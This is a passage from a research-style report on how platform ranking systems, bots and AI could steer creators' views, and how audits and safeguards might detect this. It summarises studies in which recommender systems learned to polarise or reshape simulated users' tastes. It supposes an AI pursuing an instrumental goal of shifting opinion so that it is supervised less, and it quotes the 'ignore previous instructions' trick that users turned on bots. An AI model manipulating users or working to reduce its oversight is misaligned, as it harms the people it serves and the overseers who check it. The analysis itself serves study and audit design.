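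The owner would have trouble keeping the system secret, because engineers would have to build and maintain it. Reporters found out about both the boost for Musk and the heating at TikTok. But a company could favor a political view without writing that preference into the code, by comparing several innocent-looking ranking rules and keeping the one whose side effects it liked.

It's therefore hard to infer intent from a feed's political tilt. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more common than they were in the chronological feed, and liberal posts about 3% more common. They also cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Musk bought the company. Someone may have intended this tilt, or conservative posts may have drawn more reactions.

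### A system that does better when people are predictable

A ranking system can change people even if nobody wants them to hold a particular opinion. If the company rewards the system for long-run engagement, and some people are easier to engage than others, the system can earn more reward by making other people more like those who are easier to engage.

A system scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions, or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. The incentive to change users may have no effect, because some training methods never let the system benefit from doing so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines which training methods do let the system benefit.

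In one test, a program repeatedly chose between two moves. "Cooperating" lowered its score by half a point immediately and raised it by a full point in the next round. The researchers trained the program to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should never have cooperated, and with ordinary training it almost never did. They then used population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The programs often learned to cooperate, although the scoring hadn't changed. Copies that happened to cooperate gained points from their own earlier moves, so they scored well and were kept.

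The researchers also built a toy news service. Seeing an article made a simulated user more interested in its topic, and users who saw articles they didn't care about came back less often. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Among systems with the same accuracy, it changed users more than ordinary training only when accuracy was above about 60%. Below that, it changed them less.

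A company does something similar by hand when it tests several versions of its feed and keeps the one that retains the most users. Even if its engineers build only systems that predict the next click, years of such tests could leave the company with one that changes people. Krueger and colleagues did not test this on a real platform.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Kasirzadeh and Evans rewarded a program more directly for planning ahead. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time, and earned a point per click. They assumed that seeing a post from the other side made users more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to a maximum chance of 75%. They trained the program with Q-learning, a standard method for finding actions that pay off later.

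One left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 10% chance of clicking on right-wing ones. If those chances never changed, 30 left-wing posts would earn an average of 12 clicks. Suppose instead that showing the user eight right-wing posts first (eight is an invented number) raised the 40% to its maximum of 75%. The program would then average 0.8 clicks from those eight posts and 16.5 from the next 22 left-wing posts, or 17.3 in total.

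The program learned a strategy of this kind. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session working out which side the user was on, the next quarter showing mostly posts from the opposite side, and the second half showing the posts the user now liked even more. It did this to both left-wing and right-wing users, but did not try to polarise centrists, on whom it would not have worked. A simpler program did about as well by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Even so, repeated training runs kept producing the manipulative strategy.

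Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured whether users would have welcomed the result. They represented simulated users' tastes as points on a circle and made users at some points choose less randomly, so that a recommender could satisfy them more reliably. All users started at other points. The researchers then compared three recommenders: one that optimized only for the next choice, one that planned ahead, and one that planned ahead but was penalized for changing users' tastes. The table shows how much value users got from the items they chose, judged by three different sets of tastes.

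| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but users ended up with items that had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also cut the planner's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight loss, though a company that depends on engagement might disagree. The recommender that optimized only for the next choice also changed users' tastes, though less, so a platform can't rule out the problem just by avoiding long-term planning.

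All of these results come from simulations in which the researchers assumed that recommendations change people. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup that would reward manipulation, and that real settings may differ. The simulations show that common training methods can find and exploit opportunities to manipulate people, but not how often those opportunities arise on real platforms.

They are also about readers. To steer Ines this way, a ranking system would have to be rewarded for what she posts weeks after it chose her audience. Suppose alarming food videos keep people watching longest. A system rewarded for total viewing time over a year could then earn more by showing Ines's first alarming video to viewers who will love it, even if they would have watched something else for longer that evening, because she may make fifty more. LinkedIn's 2019 system did reward future posting,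 but only over the next week and regardless of what people said.

### An AI with aims of its own

An AI system might also pursue a goal that nobody gave it. Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "instrumental goal" for an outcome that a system brings about because it leads to reward. Changing public opinion could become such a goal for an AI that would achieve more if people trusted it more or supervised it less. Creators would be useful targets because each one influences many people.

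There is no known case of an AI steering a creator's views this way, and today's published ranking systems are unlikely to do it. The model behind X's feed, for example, only predicts users' reactions. To steer creators deliberately, an AI would need a broader role, such as running a platform's distribution with little supervision, controlling many accounts, or advising creators directly. A tool like YouTube's Ask Studio might offer the easiest way, since an AI that summarises comments could emphasise the complaints after one video and the praise after another without inventing comments or changing who saw the videos.

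The first four premises are the same whoever does the steering, so it is just as uncertain whether approval would change creators' beliefs if an AI with its own aims were steering. The direction would be harder to guess, though. People often know a platform owner's politics, and a system trained on engagement will favour whatever holds attention, but an AI's unintended goal might not resemble any familiar political position.

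### Audiences made of software

Chollet suggested that some of the accounts reacting to a post could be bots. A synthetic audience is a group of AI accounts that pose as people and react to a creator's posts. Whoever runs the accounts doesn't need to control a ranking system or find real people who agree.

The closest documented case came to light in 2025, when Anthropic reported that a professional "influence-as-a-service" operation had used its AI model Claude to decide when bot accounts should like, comment on or re-share real users' posts. Claude based these decisions on each bot's political persona. According to GBHackers' *Claude AI Abused in Influence-as-a-Service Operations and Campaigns* (2025), the operation ran over 100 accounts on platforms such as X and Facebook that interacted with tens of thousands of real people. So an AI was already choosing whose opinions to reward. But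 the operation may have been trying to reach those people's followers, and there is no public evidence that it changed what the people themselves believed.

Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes a network of at least 400 accounts on X that posted only replies, apparently written by a language model. The accounts generally supported the Trump administration and praised officials such as press secretary Karoline Leavitt in replies to posts by influencers and large news outlets. They also replied approvingly to people who backed the SAVE Act, a bill requiring voters to prove their citizenship when they register. Replies often appeared 5 to 15 minutes after the original post, when its author might well have been checking how it was doing. The network averaged 390 replies a day, or about one per account. Alethea could not identify who ran it.

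Whoever ran the accounts may not have fully controlled what they said. After the US Justice Department announced in July 2025 that it would not release a list of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein's clients, some of the accounts defended the decision and others accused Trump of lying. Alethea thinks the language model was repeating real users' arguments. A synthetic audience that disagrees with itself in this way would be a poor tool for steering a creator in one direction.

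Such operations have continued. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes banning accounts that wrote short comments for American readers, blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a planning document in which the operators discussed building trustworthy personas with believable daily lives and having their accounts interact with each other so that the support looked organic.

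Most fake accounts get very little attention. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* found that a typical Russian or Chinese account received one reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* concluded that AI had made influence campaigns faster and larger, but their quality remained low. Futurism quotes Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, as saying that the pro-Trump accounts were "not really there to get engagement" and only needed people to see them occasionally among the replies.

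These are good reasons to doubt that the accounts changed public opinion, but they are weaker evidence that the replies had no effect on the authors who received them. If Ines gets a flattering comment from an account with no followers, she may read it even if nobody else does.

Buying fake engagement is a crude way to do this, and it is cheap. PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises* puts the price of 100 fake likes, 100 comments, 1,000 views and 100 followers at about €12 on YouTube and under €2 on Instagram. Someone could buy Ines the YouTube package every week for a year for about €630. NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation* describes a test in which €252 bought 17,442 fake comments, 200 likes and more than 200,000 views.

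An outsider can add reactions but can't remove the real ones, so small creators are much more exposed than famous ones. Suppose 30 of the 100 real comments under Ines's video agree with her. Adding 100 fake comments that agree would raise the share from 30% to 65%. If she had 10,000 real comments, with the same 30% agreeing, they would raise it only to 30.7%. A platform that took part could also hide real critics' comments.

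Better AI could make fake admirers more convincing. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of groups of AI agents that could join communities, adapt to the people in them and fabricate a consensus. This is a forecast, and they stress that the outcome will depend on how platforms and other institutions respond. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) argues that campaigns combining people and AI are more likely than fully automated ones, because effective campaigns still depend on local networks. For a creator, the most persuasive synthetic audience might be a few accounts that comment for months, refer to earlier videos and sometimes express disappointment in her.

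### Noise, other platforms and suspicion

Ines's opinions and posts change for many reasons, including what she reads, whom she talks to and how well she slept. Software would have trouble telling whether its choice of audience had any effect on her. But it could learn from millions of other creators. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment with two groups needs this many people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations:

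people per group ≈ 16 / d²

Detecting an effect as small as 0.02 takes 40,000 people per group, which a large platform could easily find. The platform could then try on Ines what had worked on similar creators, without ever knowing whether it worked on her. So noise makes it hard to steer a particular person reliably, but much less hard to shift creators' views on average.

Friends offer some protection, as they did in the simple learning model, but a platform can respond by making its own part of the audience more hostile.

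Competition between platforms could also protect creators. Many post the same video on YouTube, TikTok and X, and if the three owners had different political aims, their efforts to steer creators might partly cancel out. But if all three companies train their systems on engagement, those systems may reward the same alarming videos without any coordination. Competition should therefore protect creators better from an owner with unusual politics than from a system trained to keep people watching.

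Creators may also come to suspect that their admirers are bots. DW reported in 2024 that users were exposing AI accounts by telling them to ignore previous instructions and do something else, such as write a poem. A creator who suspects this will probably care less about her admirers' praise, but she may also start to dismiss genuine critics as bots, and would then be less likely to find out when she is wrong.

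### Would it be easier to change what people read?

A platform that wanted to change Ines's mind could change her own feed instead of her audience. Creators read feeds too, and there is better experimental evidence that feeds change readers' views than that audience feedback changes creators' views.

Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They did this without X's cooperation. The setting only changed what participants saw, not who saw their posts, so the results are mainly about how the feed affects people as readers.

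Among about 1,200 participants who had been using the chronological feed, those who had to switch to the algorithmic feed became more conservative than those who stayed. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Across all the questions on policy and current events, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If opinions followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle past about 5% of other people. Republicans and independents seemed to account for most of the difference. Participants did not change which party they supported, or how warmly they felt about one party compared with the other.

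Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. People who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed differed by only 0.02 standard deviations from those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election had also found that switching people to a chronological feed did not detectably change their political attitudes.

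Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference. People who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists, and would have kept seeing their posts after switching back. But the people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

Something similar could happen to a creator's audience. If a ranking system brought Ines thousands of alarmed followers and then stopped favouring them, many would stay and keep commenting, so the feedback she gets would remain tilted toward alarm after the steering ended.

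Deliberately changing a feed can also affect how people feel about the other party. Gauthier and colleagues describe an experiment in which a browser extension influenced how polarised people's feelings were by moving hostile partisan and anti-democratic posts up or down in their X feeds.

No experiment has compared the two routes by randomly varying both what creators read and who reacts to their posts. Chollet thought social feedback gave platforms far more power than an impersonal news feed would. The Likes experiment partly supports him, since Likes seemed to affect only the people who received them. But changes to the feed can also reach the many users who rarely post. AI can also now write arguments for a particular reader, as Chollet predicted it might.

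Steering creators is attractive mainly because each one may influence thousands or millions of viewers. But some of a platform's millions of creators already hold the opinion it wants those viewers to hear, and showing their videos instead of Ines's is easier than changing her mind.

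## What audits could expose steering?

An audit, run by the platform or an outsider, tests what a ranking system does. To show that a platform steers creators, an audit has to find that the platform treats posts differently depending on the opinion they express, and that creators then move toward the opinion that gets better treatment. The platform could vary how many people see a post, who sees it, or which reactions the creator sees.

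Suppose Ines posts 20 calm videos and 20 alarmed ones, and an auditor with full access to the platform's data finds these invented averages:

| | Calm videos | Alarmed videos |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Viewers who already agreed with the video | 30% | 70% |
| Comments that agree with the video | 35% | 75% |
| Top 20 comments that agree with the video | 10% | 95% |

The alarmed videos went to much friendlier viewers, and the order of the comments made the contrast look even bigger. If Ines learns from approval, this pushes her strongly toward alarm. Someone who checked only the view counts would find nothing wrong.

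The auditor would still have to show that the push changed what Ines believes. If she is more worried about food a year later, she may simply have read a persuasive book. The auditor needs to compare her with creators who started with similar views but got a different audience, preferably by chance, and to ask all of them in private what they think.

### Why does unequal reach prove so little?

Alarming videos may reach more people because more people want to watch them. A platform might show a video to everyone whose predicted chance of liking it is at least 5%. If 60,000 users meet that threshold for the cereal video and 40,000 meet it for the video about reading labels, the cereal video reaches 50% more people, even though the rule doesn't consider opinions.

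Someone inside the platform can check whether the model's predictions are fair. Suppose the model predicts that 5% of viewers will like a group of calm videos and 5% will like a group of alarmed ones. If 5% like the alarmed videos but 8% like the calm ones, the model is underrating calm videos, and viewers' tastes can't fully explain why those videos reach fewer people.

Even accurate predictions wouldn't clear the platform, because the company also decides which reactions count and may have picked the ones that favour alarm. A feed can also steer creators without anyone intending it, by giving viewers what they like. An auditor can study whether the feed changes creators' minds without knowing why it favours one side, but would need to know why before accusing the company of favouring that side.

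Auditors also need something to compare the feed with. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) mainly compares a user's filtered feed with a reference feed. For a creator's audience, the choice of reference can decide the audit's result. Suppose 60% of Ines's viewers are alarmed about food, compared with 30% of the public, 50% of her followers and 65% of people who regularly watch food videos. Her audience is then far more alarmed than the public, somewhat more alarmed than her followers and slightly less alarmed than regular food viewers.

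### What can outsiders test?

Outside researchers can post pairs of messages that differ only in stance and compare how many people see each one. For example, two messages of the same length, with the same picture, might call processed food a moderate health risk and a serious health risk. The researchers choose at random which message goes out first and which account posts it.

This takes a lot of posts because views vary so much. Researchers usually compare the logarithms of view counts, so that a few hits don't dominate the average. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the earlier rule of thumb gives roughly this many posts on each side:

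n = 16σ² / δ²

σ is the standard deviation of log views, and δ is the difference in log views that they want to detect. Suppose σ is 1.5, so about two thirds of posts get between a fifth and four and a half times the typical number of views. A 20% difference in views is a δ of ln(1.2), or about 0.182, so they need 16 × 2.25 / 0.033, or about 1,080 posts per side. The true σ will differ between platforms and kinds of account, and the table shows how the number of posts needed changes with it.

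| Difference in views | Posts per side if σ = 1.5 | Posts per side if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,960 | 1,760 |
| 20% | 1,080 | 480 |
| 50% | 220 | 97 |
| 100% | 75 | 33 |

Pairing the posts reduces these numbers. If both messages in a pair come from similar accounts on the same day, their view counts tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.5 between the log views in a pair, 540 pairs would be enough to detect the 20% difference.

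Even a clear result would mix the platform's choices with the audience's. Researchers could look at the first few minutes, before many people have reacted, but the system's early choices already depend on how users reacted to similar posts. New accounts are a poor guide to how a platform treats established creators. Researchers could ask 80 established creators to post once a week for 27 weeks, with a coin toss deciding each post's stance, which would give about 1,080 posts per side. But some of those creators would be arguing for views they don't hold, which can change what a person believes even without audience feedback.

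Creators can also donate data by pooling their dashboard figures. These can show when a video's views stopped growing, which outsiders would have to record as it happened. But a dashboard doesn't show what viewers thought about food before they watched. Researchers would have to estimate that from a survey of viewers or from what commenters, who are not typical viewers, have posted elsewhere.

Creators who volunteer for an audit may not be typical. If 10% of creators have had an unexplained drop in views, and they are five times as likely as others to join, they will make up 36% of the volunteers, and the problem will look more than three times as common as it is. Auditors can reduce this bias by recruiting creators on both sides of an issue before anything has gone wrong, then tracking them over time.

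Researchers now have a list of YouTube channels from which to recruit. *TUBE-CENSUS* (Eggleston, Handler and Pacheco, 2026) lists more than 106 million channels, collected from copies of YouTube pages that the Internet Archive saved between 2006 and the end of 2023. Each copy includes the channel's subscriber count at the time. YouTube's own data service provides only current subscriber counts and no full list of channels, while the analytics company Social Blade lists only the top 5,000.

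Researchers could invite a random sample of creators from this list to donate data, instead of relying on those who come forward with complaints. They could also follow channels that later stopped posting, to distinguish creators who changed from those who quit. They could use the subscriber counts to check whether channels on one side of an issue began to grow faster after a known change in YouTube's ranking.

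The list can't reveal steering by itself. It doesn't link channels to their videos, so researchers would have to work out each channel's stance separately. The Internet Archive saved popular channels more often, and Eggleston and colleagues don't fully understand why it saved particular pages at particular times. A channel can also gain subscribers because the platform favours it or because people like it.

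### What could a platform test from the inside?

A platform can change who sees a creator's posts and watch what the creator does next. But standard experiments assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome, and Tu and colleagues explain that redistributing feedback breaks this assumption. So LinkedIn used ego clusters, giving all of a creator's contacts in a cluster the same version of the feed.

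This works better when more of the creator's feedback comes from the cluster. Suppose 80% of it does, and the other 20% comes from people equally likely to have either feed. A creator in the treated group then gets 90% of her feedback from people with the new feed, and a creator in the comparison group gets 10%. The experiment measures 80% of the full effect and needs about 1.6 times as many clusters as it would if all the feedback came from the cluster.

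On a feed that shows posts mainly to strangers, the cluster might supply only 30% of the feedback, and the experiment would then need about 11 times as many clusters. The platform could instead apply the new rule to all of a creator's posts, whoever sees them, as Twitter did when it boosted randomly chosen users. But a feed has limited space, so posts that gain reach push down other people's posts, including those of creators in the comparison group. The difference between the groups would therefore overstate the effect of the boost.

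To test for steering, a platform could give some randomly chosen creators a more representative audience than its usual ranking does, while keeping the number of viewers the same. If the usual ranking steers people, these creators' opinions should gradually diverge from those of creators who keep the usual ranking. The reverse experiment, deliberately giving creators a slanted audience, would be hard to justify ethically.

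Independent researchers would then have to survey the creators in private. They should survey them before the experiment, soon after it and again some months later, and mix the important questions with others, as the Leipzig researchers did. It would also help to ask creators what they think the public believes, since their impression of public opinion may change first.

By the same rule of thumb, detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,600 completed surveys per group. If one creator in ten replies, the researchers must invite 16,000 per group. They also have to follow up with creators who have stopped posting, or selection bias could distort the result.

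Auditing an AI that summarises comments would be much cheaper, because it doesn't require real viewers. A tester could write 100 comments, 70 that agree with a video and 30 that object, and ask for a summary. She could then swap the stances of the video and all the comments and ask again. If, across many sets of comments, the summaries include objections when the video's stance is calm but omit them when it is alarmed, the tool is distorting the feedback.

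### Could an auditor test the algorithm directly?

In *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, Cen and Shah (2020) designed a test of whether an algorithm follows rules that require it to treat two kinds of input similarly. For example, a regulator might require that left-wing and right-wing users get similar medical advice about COVID-19. The auditor runs the algorithm for two users who differ only in their politics and compares the resulting feeds. The users can be hypothetical, and the auditor doesn't need to see the code or anyone's personal data.

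In the simplest case, the auditor scores each post on one scale, such as how alarming it is from 0 to 10. The algorithm fails if the average scores of the two feeds differ by at least:

σ × √(2 × 3.84 / m)

Here m is the number of posts in each feed, σ is the standard deviation of scores within a feed, and 3.84 is the value that limits false alarms to 5%. With 50 posts per feed and a σ of 2, the algorithm fails if the averages differ by about 0.78 points or more. With 5,000 posts, the limit is about 0.08.

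Cen and Shah proved that, as feeds get longer, an algorithm that treats both users identically will fail the audit at most 5% of the time. They also argue that if an algorithm passes, even the "most gullible user", whose decisions depend entirely on the feed, would make practically the same decisions after seeing either feed. But the proof assumes that the algorithm draws each post independently, while real feeds often avoid showing several similar posts in a row. The audit can also miss fairly large differences between short feeds.

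Platforms can pass more easily by showing more varied posts, because the limit rises with σ. If σ in the example doubled to 4, the averages could differ by almost 1.6 points. Cen and Shah see this as an advantage because it gives platforms a reason to show right-wing users some advice from left-wing outlets and vice versa. But a platform that wanted to favour one side could use the extra variety to hide that it was doing so.

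The test examines what readers see, but an auditor could reverse it to examine who sees a creator's posts, which the paper doesn't do. She would submit a calm and an alarmed version of the same video, get back the list of people the system would show each one to, and compare the share in each group who already agreed with the version they would see. With 1,000 viewers for each version and agreement near 50%, a gap of about 4.4 percentage points would be enough for the platform to fail. The platform would have to let her submit hypothetical posts, and she would need some measure of what users think. The audit also wouldn't test the order of the comments or whether creators' views had changed.

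A dishonest platform could give the auditor one algorithm and its users another, and publishing code doesn't rule this out. A ranking model's behaviour depends partly on the numbers it learned in training, and without them an auditor can't calculate which of Ines's videos would score higher. Unpublished settings, like the switch that Peter Mick couldn't check on X, can also affect its behaviour.

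Cryptography can let outsiders check which model scored a post without the platform publishing the model. The platform first publishes a short code, like a fingerprint, calculated from all the model's learned numbers. It can't later swap in another model without changing the fingerprint. When the model scores a post, the platform produces a mathematical proof that the score came from the model with that fingerprint. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything about the model's numbers.

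Proofs take a lot of computation for large models, but the platform needn't produce one for every score. If it records its results in advance and an auditor later picks 300 at random, she has a 95% chance of catching a platform that cheats on 1% of its results. The proofs show only that the platform used the model it committed to, and that model could still favour alarming content, or the platform could feed it false information about a user. The auditor would therefore want both the proofs, to check that users get the published model, and the matched inputs, to see how that model behaves.

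### Can researchers get the data?

Researchers outside social media companies have lost some of their best tools. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from platforms that about a tenth of the EU's population uses each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reports that these include services from Meta, X, Google, LinkedIn and TikTok, and that the European Commission added Reddit in August 2026. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. Researchers can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts. For other data, a national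 regulator must first vet them. Coimisiún na Meán usually makes that decision, because most of the big platforms have their EU base in Ireland.

An audit for steering needs the second route because the makeup of a creator's audience isn't public. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out how this route works and gives examples of data that researchers can request. These include records of what individual users saw and how they reacted, data behind personalised recommendations, and the results of experiments on new features. The regulation doesn't mention creators' dashboards.

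Researchers could sort those records by post instead of by viewer to rebuild a creator's audience. If they had the records of a random 1% of users, a video with 10,000 viewers would appear in about 100 of them, enough to estimate to within 10 percentage points the share of viewers who already agreed with it. Pooling 25 such videos would narrow the margin of error to about 2 points if few viewers saw more than one of them. The experimental results could be just as useful. LinkedIn has tested how feedback affects whether people post again, and researchers could ask whether such experiments also changed what people posted.

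Platforms can't supply data on creators' private beliefs, so researchers would have to run their own survey and link the answers to the platform's data. The regulation envisages combining data from different sources. Researchers must also show that their project concerns a "systemic risk" in the EU. The Act lists harm to civic discourse, elections and public health among these risks, so a study of political commentators would probably qualify, and a study of food channels might.

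The second route had produced very little by the autumn of 2026. It opened on 28 October 2025. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had still not approved any by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

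One team applied for TikTok data on the day the access route opened and was rejected almost four months later. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) reports that the application failed five of the seven criteria, even though two team members had previously taken part in a pilot project on this kind of access. Among other things, the regulator found that the team hadn't proved it could keep the data secure or adequately explained that it was free of commercial interests.

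Researchers also have to name the data they want without knowing what a platform holds, a problem that Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* calls the "data standoff". Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller described those published so far as superficial. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the law never defines "data", and argues that companies exploit this by offering only ready-made, anonymous totals. A total can show how many people saw Ines's video, but not whether those viewers had loved her last one.

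A platform can't refuse simply because the data are commercially sensitive, though it can ask for stricter security. It can also object that the data don't exist, which could easily be true of a table showing how many of each creator's viewers agreed with her beforehand. Researchers would do better to ask for the raw records and build the table themselves.

Public data are easier to get, but access depends heavily on the company. Bruns reported in March 2026 that X had rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok had approved about three quarters. The European Commission has fined X under the Act. It has now issued preliminary findings against four platforms on researchers' access to data, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta breach their transparency obligations*.

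Regulators have stronger powers than researchers because large platforms must explain their algorithms to regulators. The platforms must also pay for independent audits every year and publish the results. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the reports as long, legalistic and often hard to understand. The reports cover risks such as illegal content, harm to children and threats to free expression. A regulator that suspected steering could ask the platform for the comparisons in Ines's table without waiting for a researcher to apply.

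### How could steering escape an audit?

A platform can change its algorithm during a study, deliberately or not. X changed some of its weights between August and December 2026, so a test that ran through the autumn would have averaged over different systems. Suppose a platform gives one side a 20% advantage but switches it off half the time. This halves the average difference in log views, so researchers need four times as many posts to detect it, about 4,330 per side instead of 1,080. Knowing the dates of the changes would help, and under the EU regulation platforms should give vetted researchers documentation such as change logs.

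Platforms may also recognise the test. A few dozen new accounts that post near-identical messages on a schedule look much like a spam network. The platform might limit their reach for that reason alone, in which case the researchers would learn only how it treats suspected spam.

Personalisation can make a large effect on some creators hard to detect. Suppose a platform halved the reach of calm videos for one creator in a hundred, perhaps the ones it expected to respond most. Researchers who tested only those creators would need about 75 posts on each side of the comparison to detect the effect. If they sampled all creators at random, the average difference would be so small that they would need about 750,000. If the platform pushed some creators toward alarm and others toward calm, the average difference could be zero however many posts they collected.

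An auditor can choose in advance which creators a steering system would most likely target, such as undecided creators with many followers, and test them separately. Searching through hundreds of groups afterwards would turn up some apparent steering by chance.

Even an accurate count can mislead an auditor about which side a platform favors. In Chen and Zaman's simulated campaign to help Donald Trump, an auditor who counted the shadow-banned accounts on each side could have concluded that the platform was working against him.

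## What would protect creators?

Safeguards can act at each step of the loop. A platform could give viewers different buttons, tell creators who was watching, or collect reactions from people the ranking system didn't pick. Creators can look at less of their feedback, and the law can require platforms to explain their choices. Buttons for rating trust have the best experimental support, but their value depends on the judgment of the viewers who use them. None of the studies described so far tested the other two platform changes, which address the choice of audience most directly, and EU law mostly leaves that choice to the platform.

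### Buttons that ask about trust

Ines can see from a like that someone enjoyed the cereal video, but not whether they thought it was true. In *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms*, Globig, Holtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether other buttons would encourage people to share accurate posts. They showed 106 Democrats and Republicans 100 posts from a fact-checking website, half of them true, with buttons for "like", "dislike", "trust" and "distrust". People pressed "trust" 10 percentage points more often on true posts than on false ones, compared with 6 points for "like". They pressed "distrust" 16 points more often on false posts than on true ones, compared with 3 points for "dislike".

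New participants then decided which posts to share. They thought others were reacting live, but the reaction counts came from the first experiment. In one experiment, each person saw a single kind of reaction or none. In another, each person saw likes and dislikes together, trusts and distrusts together, or no reactions. That experiment used only posts that Democrats and Republicans had trusted about equally. The table shows how much more often people shared true posts than false ones, in percentage points.

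| Feedback on shared posts | One kind of reaction (288 people) | Both kinds (391 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| Likes, dislikes | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| Trusts, distrusts | 18.0 | 10.1 |

Trust buttons didn't make people share less overall, and both results held up when the researchers repeated the experiments with new participants.

At the end, participants rated the accuracy of each post from 0 to 100. Someone who answered 50 every time would be wrong by 50 points on average. In the experiment with 288 people, those who got trust or distrust feedback were wrong by 47.2 points, compared with 50.6 for those who got likes or dislikes. Trust feedback also improved accuracy in both repeat experiments, but not in the separate experiment with 391 people. The effect on belief therefore seems small, and less reliable than the effect on sharing.

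The effect may also have little to do with reward, because anyone who shared a post learned how many people distrusted it, which is a good clue to whether it was true. Participants also shared and rated other people's posts in the same session, so the experiments don't show whether trust buttons would change a view that a creator had argued for herself.

On a ranked feed, the share of viewers who press "trust" would also depend on whom the ranking system shows the post to. Suppose 60% of alarmed viewers would trust a false claim about cereal, compared with 10% of everyone else. If 10% of viewers are alarmed, 15% of the audience will trust the claim. If the ranking system finds an audience that is 60% alarmed, 40% will. Ines might take this more seriously than likes, because 4,000 people saying they trust her sounds like evidence that she is right. Opponents could also press "distrust" on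 accurate posts they dislike, and sellers of fake likes could sell fake trusts.

### Hiding the likes

A platform can instead show less of the feedback it has collected. Instagram's trials are the best-known attempt, but they mostly changed what other people saw. According to the Shorenstein Center's Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative, the prototype, known inside the company as Project Daisy, hid like counts from viewers but still showed creators their own. Ines would therefore have received the same feedback as before.

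Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts* reports that, after more than two years of testing, Instagram concluded that hiding likes did not noticeably reduce the pressure people felt. Employees wrote on an internal slide from 2020 that they had seen no change in "overall well-being measures", according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by the website Screenagers. Total use of the app hardly changed either. Bloomberg News' *Instagram will let users hide likes. Follower counts are staying* explains that some people used it more because they felt less pressure, while others used it less because they couldn't see what was popular.

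Instagram's owner, Facebook, then made hiding likes optional (Facebook, 2021). Bloomberg News reports that users could also hide their own counts from themselves, which would change the feedback a creator sees. But people who choose to hide their counts probably differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups wouldn't show the effect of hiding them.

Ben Grosser objects in *Why Instagram’s Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt* that Instagram left every other number in place when it hid likes. A creator who can't see likes can still count comments and new followers, so Instagram's trials are weak evidence against hiding feedback more thoroughly.

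Hiding likes may have changed what professionals post. In *What Influences Influencers?*, Ramaprasad and Choi (2022) studied influencers in East Asia, where Instagram began hiding likes in September 2019. Afterwards, the influencers posted more product endorsements and more about themselves, especially those with many followers. Their sales also rose, so they may have changed their posts to earn more money rather than because they felt freer without likes.

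Platforms can also hide who liked a post, which might help a creator hear from people who agree with her but don't want others to know. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) compared 153,704 posts by 1,045 accounts on X from before and after X made this change. The change did not increase likes on posts that might embarrass the people who liked them, such as political ones. In a survey experiment with 203 X users, some said they would be slightly more willing to like such posts in private, but average willingness didn't change significantly.

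### Telling creators who was watching

A dashboard could correct Ines's mistake about the public by comparing her viewers with the platform's users. Suppose it reports that 60% of her viewers regularly watch alarming food videos, compared with 10% of all users. It also reports that 90% of those regulars approved of her latest video, and 20% of her other viewers did. The same approval rates then give two very different totals:

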